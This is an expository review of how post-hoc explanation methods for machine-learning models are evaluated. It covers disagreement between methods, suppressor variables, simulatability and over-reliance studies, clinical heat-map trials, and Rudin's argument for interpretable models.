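Without a reliable test, people have to decide for themselves what to do when explanations disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, but did not expect the numbers to match.

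Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they took each method's 11 highest-ranked words and counted how many appeared in the same position on the lists from two methods. For most pairs of methods, the share was under 10%. But on photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

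Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different quantities, not because any method is in error. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so a data scientist who knows which of these they need can ignore the other pair.

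Few participants in a second study resolved disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicted a defendant's risk category. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is risky when looking for a bug, because a correct explanation of a faulty model should look odd.

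The paper's headline figure is that in 86% of responses, participants either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or didn't know how to resolve them. This figure comes from only the 14 participants who had encountered the problem at work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

The sign of an attribution score, which 19 of the 25 interviewees considered critical, may be especially unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores with the effects of directly altering 116 internal features of a language model. The size of SHAP's scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 in a linear setting and 0.28 with a small neural network. Integrated Gradients did about the same. Neither method's scores correlated significantly with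 the direction of the effects in either setting, although the weights of a simple classifier reached 0.41 in the linear one.

Explanation methods can agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement does not prove that they are correct. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept agreement between methods as a sign of trustworthiness only if each method is robust by itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model to make explanation methods agree. This may reduce confusion for users, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right once the model has been trained to produce it.

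### Planting the answer

Researchers can also generate data for which they know what the explanation should find. They add a feature that determines the label, train a model until it predicts the label well, and check whether the explanation finds the feature. The test of concept vectors with captioned photographs and the re-examination of guided backpropagation with added shapes both worked this way. Chaszczewicz describes a version for networks that classify graphs, in which researchers add small patterns of connected points to random graphs.

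Researchers who plant a feature know where the information is, but the model may not use all of it. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) imagine a classifier that recognises a cat from one half of its body and an explanation that highlights the other half. The explanation scores well against a hand-drawn outline because every highlighted pixel belongs to the cat, even though the classifier used none of those pixels. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting a single cue and checking that the model fails without it.

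Results from simple data with planted answers may also not hold for real data. Tomsett and colleagues first tried generating images with known answers, but this restricted them to very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

### A feature that is used but says nothing about the outcome

Planted data has exposed a deeper problem, which is that "used by the model" and "related to the outcome" can come apart. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, take the following case from earlier work by Haufe and others. A signal z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model has to predict it from two measurements:

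x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The second measurement, x₂, is pure noise η, which is independent of z, so a model given only x₂ could do no better than chance. But x₂ is useful as a suppressor variable, because subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise and leaves exactly z. The best model is therefore x₁ − x₂. If the noise is normally distributed with variance 9, the sign of x₁ alone is right about 63% of the time, while x₁ − x₂ is always right.

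Suppose z = 1 and η = 3, so the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Different measures of importance give these results:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, interventional | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Rise in average squared error if the feature is deleted | 10 | 9 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last measure gives x₂ a score of zero. Even conditional SHAP credits it, because once x₁ = 4 is known, learning the noise determines the signal. Wilming and colleagues prove that, in a more general version of this problem, most of the popular methods they studied credit suppressors. Deletion tests also credit suppressors, so they would penalize an explanation that gave x₂ a score of zero.

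A model's use of a suppressor can look like a mistake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may use age to correct for that. A doctor who sees a large score for age might reject the model for relying on something irrelevant. Similarly, a large score for a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from another feature.

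*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. Most popular methods fail by that standard. But removing x₂ would ruin the model, so the large score for x₂ is correct for a developer deciding which features to keep. Someone studying the disease needs the stricter standard, which post-hoc methods cannot meet by examining the model alone. The formula x₁ − x₂ would be the same if x₂ predicted the outcome on its own, so distinguishing the two cases requires the data.

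Even "used by the model" has two meanings here. Changing only the recorded x₂ from 3 to 4 changes the output from 1 to 0. But if the noise itself rises from 3 to 4, both measurements rise and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues question the whole notion of a model "using" a feature because of such cases.

### Finding bugs in practice

Debugging offers a practical test of these methods, because a developer who suspects that a model relies on a wrong cue can remove the cue and check whether the output changes. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin and colleagues, reports the best-known success. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In the paper, an image classifier recognised horses well on a standard test, but heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation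 showed that on some photographs it was responding to a photographer's tag in the corner. Removing the tag changed the answer, and adding it to a picture of a car made the classifier answer "horse".

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found similar shortcuts in networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did much worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and the maps helped to identify it.

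In both studies the cue was visible, compact and obviously irrelevant once highlighted. Adebayo and others tested harder cases in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). When they trained a network on images in which each dog breed always appeared against the same kind of background, the maps highlighted the background. But the maps were little help in recognising that a network had learned from mislabelled examples.

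A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), tested whether explanations would reveal a cue that the user did not already suspect. The researchers planted cues in the training images, such as a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background. Someone who knew the cue could generate explanations for images that contained it and check whether the explanations reflected it. For someone who did not know the cue, the explanations were mostly ineffective, especially for blur, which has no location that a heat map could mark. Some feature attributions also suggested that the model relied on a cue it did not use.

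If a map highlights a watermark, developers therefore have good reason to edit the watermark out and rerun the model. A map that shows nothing unusual is little reason to stop looking for problems. Even when the model does depend on a feature, developers still have to interpret that dependence. Wilming and colleagues classify watermarks as confounders, which are related to the label in the training data and can mislead the model when that relation breaks. They note that explanation methods do not distinguish confounders from suppressors, although developers would usually want to remove confounders and keep suppressors.

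## Do explanations help people judge a model?

A person can read a faithful explanation and still not know what the model will do next. To test whether explanations help with this, researchers ask people to predict the model's outputs. A model's simulatability is how well people can predict its outputs, and an explanation is useful in this sense if seeing it improves their predictions.

The test has two forms. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of that input, such as a film review with a few words replaced.

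### Predicting the model's outputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both forms of the test. Some earlier studies had asked people to predict the model's output on the same inputs that were explained to them. This can give away the answer, since some explanations, such as LIME's, include a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the ones explained. They also first measured how well people predicted the model without explanations.

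They used two kinds of data. A text network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right on 81% of test reviews. A tabular network predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 and was right on 83%. Participants saw explanations from one of five methods:

- LIME showed five features with their weights in the surrogate model.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably make the same prediction.
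- Prototype showed the known case that the model treated as most similar to the input, with up to six features that mattered to the match.
- Decision Boundary edited the input one word or feature at a time until the prediction flipped, and showed the last few steps.
- Composite combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, with explanations only in the second. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which kept participants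 from succeeding by always giving the true label.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after the explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
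| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's on tabular data and Prototype's in the counterfactual test. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for Prototype. If explanations had no effect, about one of the 20 changes would still be significant by chance. Prototype is not a post-hoc method, because it replaces the network's final layer with one that compares cases. LIME on tabular data is therefore the only clear success for a post-hoc explanation, though the study could have missed others because its sample was small.

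One test item shows how an explanation can be accurate but useless for predicting the model's output. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. The altered version called the film "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it as negative. Anchor's rule was that the review contained "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new version. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91, so nothing suggested that changing three of those words would flip the rating. After the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

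Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reason for an output. LIME and Composite received some of the highest ratings, although Composite did not clearly improve participants' predictions. Higher ratings did not reliably predict correct answers. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether explanations help users predict a model's outputs.

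A person may fail these tests because the explanation lacks the necessary information or because they cannot use that information. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, test for the first problem by training a second machine-learning model on exactly what a participant would see. If the second model can't learn to answer the questions, people probably can't either. They tried this on forward simulation, on detecting errors in training data, and on judging whether raising a feature would raise the output. When the second model did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too. The simulation does not account for human biases, and Chen and colleagues intend it to help choose explanations for a human study, not to replace the study.

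With image classifiers, the type of explanation also seems to matter. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on medical images, describes a study that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactual images led to significantly better understanding than the two attribution methods, as well as more trust and satisfaction. This is broadly consistent with Hase and Bansal's finding that results differ between methods, but the participants were not medical experts, and none of the three groups went without explanations. The study therefore ranks the methods without showing whether LIME or relevance propagation was better than nothing. In the captioned-photograph experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who used saliency maps did little better than guessing. (Explanations that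 language models write about themselves raise further problems for simulation tests.)

### Right advice and wrong advice

Most people who see explanations in their jobs have to make a decision using the model's advice, not predict what the model will do. They can accept or reject the advice, and accepting it when it is wrong is called over-reliance. An explanation should ideally make people more willing to accept right advice and less willing to accept wrong advice, but it may make them accept more advice whether or not it is right.

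Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 cases, and the person can then change their answer. Explanations make the person more willing to switch to the AI's answer:

| First answers | Cases | Finally right, no explanation | Finally right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 10 | 7 | 4 |
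| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 80 |

Accuracy rises by three points, although the person now accepts wrong advice in six of ten cases instead of three. The AI alone would also have been right 80 times, so the person does not improve on it. Someone who could always tell when the AI was right would be right 90 times. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI do better together than either would alone.

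Whether explanations seem to help also depends on what they are compared with. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier experiments and found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than on their own. But it found no effect of explanations when the comparison group saw the predictions alone, so the improvement appears to come from the predictions. Haag (2026), in a newer meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, still describes the individual findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others negligible or negative effects.

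In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. MIT Sloan reports that the analysis covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, and that the combinations did significantly worse. The average difference was −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Having the AI explain its advice did not significantly change this result.

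Individual experiments show the same pattern. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this.

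A null result like this one can come from two opposite effects cancelling out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations made no detectable difference overall, but they improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

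The re-analysis also compares the participants with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this explained little of the gap in their performance. How often a person follows the AI can matter less than which cases they follow it in. In the 100-case example, the person and the AI disagree 30 times. Someone who follows the AI in 20 of those cases gets 90 answers right if they pick the 20 where the AI is right, but only about 77 if they pick at random.

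Trusting an AI more does not help people judge when to rely on it. In the experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), interfaces that explained the AI's advice improved users' understanding and trust, but users also relied on the AI too much. Users who trusted the AI more or felt they understood it better tended to agree with it more, and the paper concludes that increased trust and sense of understanding partly explain the over-reliance. Participants who scored higher on an objective measure of whether they knew which features mattered made better decisions, but they also relied on the AI more.

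One reason may be that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without weighing the explanation's content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment that supports this interpretation. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the kinds of support they liked and trusted least.

### Feature scores, examples and checking

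A list of feature scores often gives people little to check. It may show that a high income raised a prediction, which sounds reasonable whether or not the prediction is correct. Similar past cases with known outcomes are easier to compare with one's own experience. Chen (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that feature scores increased over-reliance on the model without improving decisions. In the same study, examples led to better decisions than feature scores and helped people and the model together do better than either alone.

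*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested explanations on two tasks, one with tables of personal data and one with short biographies. It found that examples were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance in either task. On the tables, participants who saw feature scores did worse than the control group. The paper also tested AI models that process text and images as substitutes for human participants. On the biographies, these models were poor substitutes for people who needed advice, because the models were already so accurate without it that explanations had little room to help.

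Examples can also make people accept too much. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measures two rates separately:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's right answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first keeps their answer against the AI's wrong one.

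In the 100-case example, explanations raise relative AI reliance from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower relative self-reliance from 0.7 to 0.4. The experiment found a similar trade-off. Relative AI reliance was 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points higher with example-based explanations than with feature scores (99% confidence interval), but participants who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice. Examples may therefore improve average accuracy when the AI is usually right, while making people more likely to accept its mistakes.

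*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people outperform the AI only when they let people verify its answer. If an AI recommends an exit from a maze and draws the route to it, anyone can trace the route and see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on a photograph does not allow a similar check, because knowing where the network responded does not establish that its label is correct. This would explain why only a few experiments find that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

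Even when people can check an explanation, they may not think it worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected over-reliance. Explanations reduced it when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. This is evidence against the view that over-reliance is an unavoidable human bias, but few professional decisions come with an explanation as easy to check as a route through a maze.

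Systems can also require people to do some checking before they accept the advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends prompting people to consider why the AI might be wrong, along with other steps that slow them down. Such prompts address inattention, but they cannot supply information missing from the explanation.

### Heat maps in medicine

Medical images seem well suited to saliency maps. A radiologist knows where signs of disease should appear, so a map that highlights something else might indicate a faulty prediction. This works only if the map is faithful to the model and the radiologist notices the problem and acts on it.

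In a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Saporta, Rajpurkar and others tested whether saliency maps found disease in the right places. They compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten conditions common in chest X-rays, such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps consistently did worse than radiologists. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

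The maps could have scored badly whether or not they were faithful. Suppose a network detects pneumonia partly from a letter that the hospital's equipment prints on the X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the letter and score badly against a radiologist's outline of the lungs. An unfaithful map might also score badly, by missing a diseased area that the network did use. The comparison does show that clinicians shouldn't treat the highlighted area as an outline of the disease.

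In a trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians could use heat maps to recognise a biased model. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All participants saw advice from both reasonably accurate and deliberately biased models. Half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

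The biased models gave advice based on irrelevant facts. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. As the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, the network behind this advice had learned to predict age, and its maps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. These are the changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%, in percentage points:

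| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps reduced the harm to clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps could have had a moderate benefit or done a small harm. Even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

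At least some of the maps in this trial appear to have been faithful. The network had learned to recognise age, and the map marked bones that reveal age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the map and what it implies about the model. A bright patch over the spine does not show that the model is estimating age, and a busy clinician may take it for imprecision. More faithful maps alone would not solve this problem.

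The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which maps also added little. Each surgeon read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the last increase was not significant. Because the map always came last, even the extra 0.8 points could reflect another look at the scan. The study did not establish whether the maps were faithful, so we can't tell whether faithful maps would also add little. It was one of only eight studies in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

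Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM explanations high ratings for understandability and trust. These ratings are weak evidence that Grad-CAM would improve a diagnosis, because ratings predicted accuracy poorly in Hase and Bansal's experiment. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that some studies described as measuring reliance recorded only how much people changed their decisions after seeing the AI's output, which doesn't show whether the decisions got better or worse.

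Researchers can study the effect of wrong explanations by creating them on purpose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an AI that recommends insulin doses and lists how much each feature contributed. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features, and experts checked that the results did not match any plausible clinical situation. Clinicians first chose a dose alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and then with the false explanation, without knowing it was false. If clinicians become as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, their confidence does not depend on what the explanation says. Ten cases are too few to measure the effect precisely, but larger trials could use the same design.

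Written explanations carry a similar risk. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4, a language model, gave reasons for its recommendations. Readers took detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to the model even when it was wrong.

Trials that include only correct advice cannot detect this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so an explanation that made clinicians agree with everything would also have done well. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

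## Are post-hoc explanations good enough for high-stakes decisions?

When an explanation adds little to a doctor's or a judge's accuracy, one option is to replace the model instead of looking for a better explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using models that are interpretable by design for bail, parole, medical treatment and similar decisions. She argues mainly that any post-hoc explanation must sometimes misdescribe the model, and that an interpretable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one.

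### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong for some inputs. If a readable explanation matched the model on every input, people could use it instead of the model. They keep the opaque model because no such explanation exists. If a surrogate model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and she thinks that is enough to make both models untrustworthy.

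A judge could check whether the surrogate gives the same output as the model for a particular defendant, but the two can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

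She would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can still help someone investigate whether scores differ by race, but it would mislead a judge who mistook it for the model's calculation.

Rudin defines an explanation as a surrogate model, and her argument is strong against explanations of that kind. It does not cover narrower statements about a model, such as a counterfactual or a gradient, which are incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

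Rudin also objects that post-hoc explanations can be incomplete. Even a saliency map that marks the right pixels does not show what the network did with them. Maps for different labels can look nearly the same, as they did with guided backpropagation, but researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the similarity.

Some of her objections would apply even if the explanation were perfect. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

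1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

With three entries it would be about 3%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know COMPAS leaves it out. If they could read the model, they would see the omission.

COMPAS is a poor example of the problem with deep networks, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. Publishing it would solve much of the problem with COMPAS without requiring a new model, but publishing a deep network's weights would not make the network interpretable.

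### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises. The chart plots no data and its axes have no units. Her own counterexample is a complete model for predicting arrest within two years:

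1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS produced it by minimising

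share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute. The comparison shows that the extra questions in COMPAS didn't make it more accurate, but it doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to decide whether someone goes to jail.

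Credit scoring gave a similar result. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize. She had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

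Rudin suggests a reason for these results. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. She suspects that large sets are common but does not prove it.

Many models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. Choosing a readable one lets people check how it reached a decision, but does not show that its reasons are the only ones the data support.

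Readable models can need explaining too, as *No silver bullet* (2023) argues. In the list above, a 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets the first rule, so he might think his age was the reason for the prediction, but the third rule would still predict his arrest if he were 30. He can see which rule produced the output, but he still has to work out what would have changed it.

All of Rudin's evidence so far comes from tables whose columns have clear meanings, and she makes her strongest claims about that kind of data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) objects that interpretable models cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. If an opaque model saved more patients, insisting on an interpretable one would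 be hard to justify. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, but her experience was mainly in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance.

### Interpretable networks for images and text

A short list of rules about pixels can't classify images, so interpretable image classifiers need a different structure. Rudin and others developed networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, called prototypes. A bird might score high for "clay-colored sparrow" because its head resembles one training sparrow's head and its throat resembles another's. The final score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from, though harder to train. But the network still uses many opaque layers to measure how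 similar two heads are.

Lobet and Chiaromonte avoid prototypes. A linear classifier has one fixed weight for each pixel, while their networks, called PiNets, compute a new set of weights π(x) for every image x. The simplest version multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the results:

y = a + Σ π(x) · x

The weights serve as the heat map. The score y is computed from them by simple arithmetic, so the map is necessarily accurate about how the score adds up. But it cannot show why a pixel received a large weight, because the deep network that computes the weights is as hard to interpret as any other.

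Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on detecting triangles in artificial images of squares, circles and triangles. They report no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network, but the task was probably too easy to reveal one, since they generally expected at least 98% accuracy on validation images before saving a network. One version had a badly chosen decoder, the part that turns the network's internal features into weights. It still predicted accurately, but its maps looked random. People could learn nothing from them, even though the network used exactly those maps to calculate its scores.

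After the researchers tuned the cut-off between important and unimportant pixels, the improved designs marked the triangles about as well as Grad-CAM did for an ordinary network. Adding 25 correct maps to the training data made the results nearly perfect, but this requires someone to know the correct maps in advance.

Text has a larger example in Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built so that its score for an output word piece y is a sum:

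score(y) = Σ φ(c, y) + ρ(y)

Here φ(c, y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. The company extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, gave each a label and a description, and trained the model to use them. It also trained the model on passages with some word pieces hidden, so hiding a word to test its importance gives the model a familiar kind of input instead of an off-manifold one.

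*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. A more direct test compared models trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. Models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. These are a company's results for its own model, and independent replication would make them much stronger.

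The guarantee also does not cover the concepts' labels. A concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. Its score would still correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the label would mislead anyone checking for discrimination. Guide Labs accepts this risk and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

A judge can work through Rudin's four-line list by hand, but nobody can do that with the layers that compute the weights of a PiNet or the concepts of Steerling-8B. In these networks, interpretability by design applies mainly to the last step of the calculation. They offer more interpretability than a post-hoc method can guarantee, but much less than Rudin's list provides.

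### The case for keeping post-hoc explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximation can produce knowledge. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models that are strictly false, because they know roughly where the simplifications are and test the conclusions. Oh calls this standard "bounded factivity" and applies it to post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so Oh sees no reason to accept interpretable models and reject post-hoc explanations.

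The main evidence is a study by Klein and others, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreatic tissue and used several explanation methods to find which parts of the tissue mattered. Researchers usually concentrate on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to measure how far clusters of hormone-producing cells were from fat cells. The clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after the team controlled for age, sex and body-mass index.

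The finding about fat cells rests on the measurements, not the heat maps. If the maps had been wrong, the measurements would probably have shown no difference, and the team would have lost some time. A defendant has no such protection if a judge relies on a wrong explanation at a bail hearing. Oh's argument is convincing for research that tests its hypotheses, but it does not transfer easily to decisions about individuals. Oh limits the argument to science and acknowledges that it relies on a single case study and offers no way to measure whether an explanation is accurate enough.

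*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) addresses decisions about individuals. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and patients still rely on those explanations. Hatherley and colleagues ask why software should meet a higher standard. They argue that an explanation can help a doctor predict how a system will respond to different inputs, even if it does not reproduce the system's reasoning.

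They also cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and others, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than with the opaque system alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other clinician trials found no significant benefit from saliency maps, and Hatherley and colleagues call for more research on when the maps help. To limit over-reliance, they suggest requiring doctors to reach their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the AI's recommendation.

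Hatherley and colleagues distinguish justifying a decision from reporting its cause. Suppose a manager cites a lack of money when rejecting a project, but the real cause is fear that the project would threaten the manager's job. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject the project. But the researchers admit that the stated reason is a poor guide to action, because finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, a loan applicant who receives a reasonable but unfaithful explanation could pay off a debt and be refused again.

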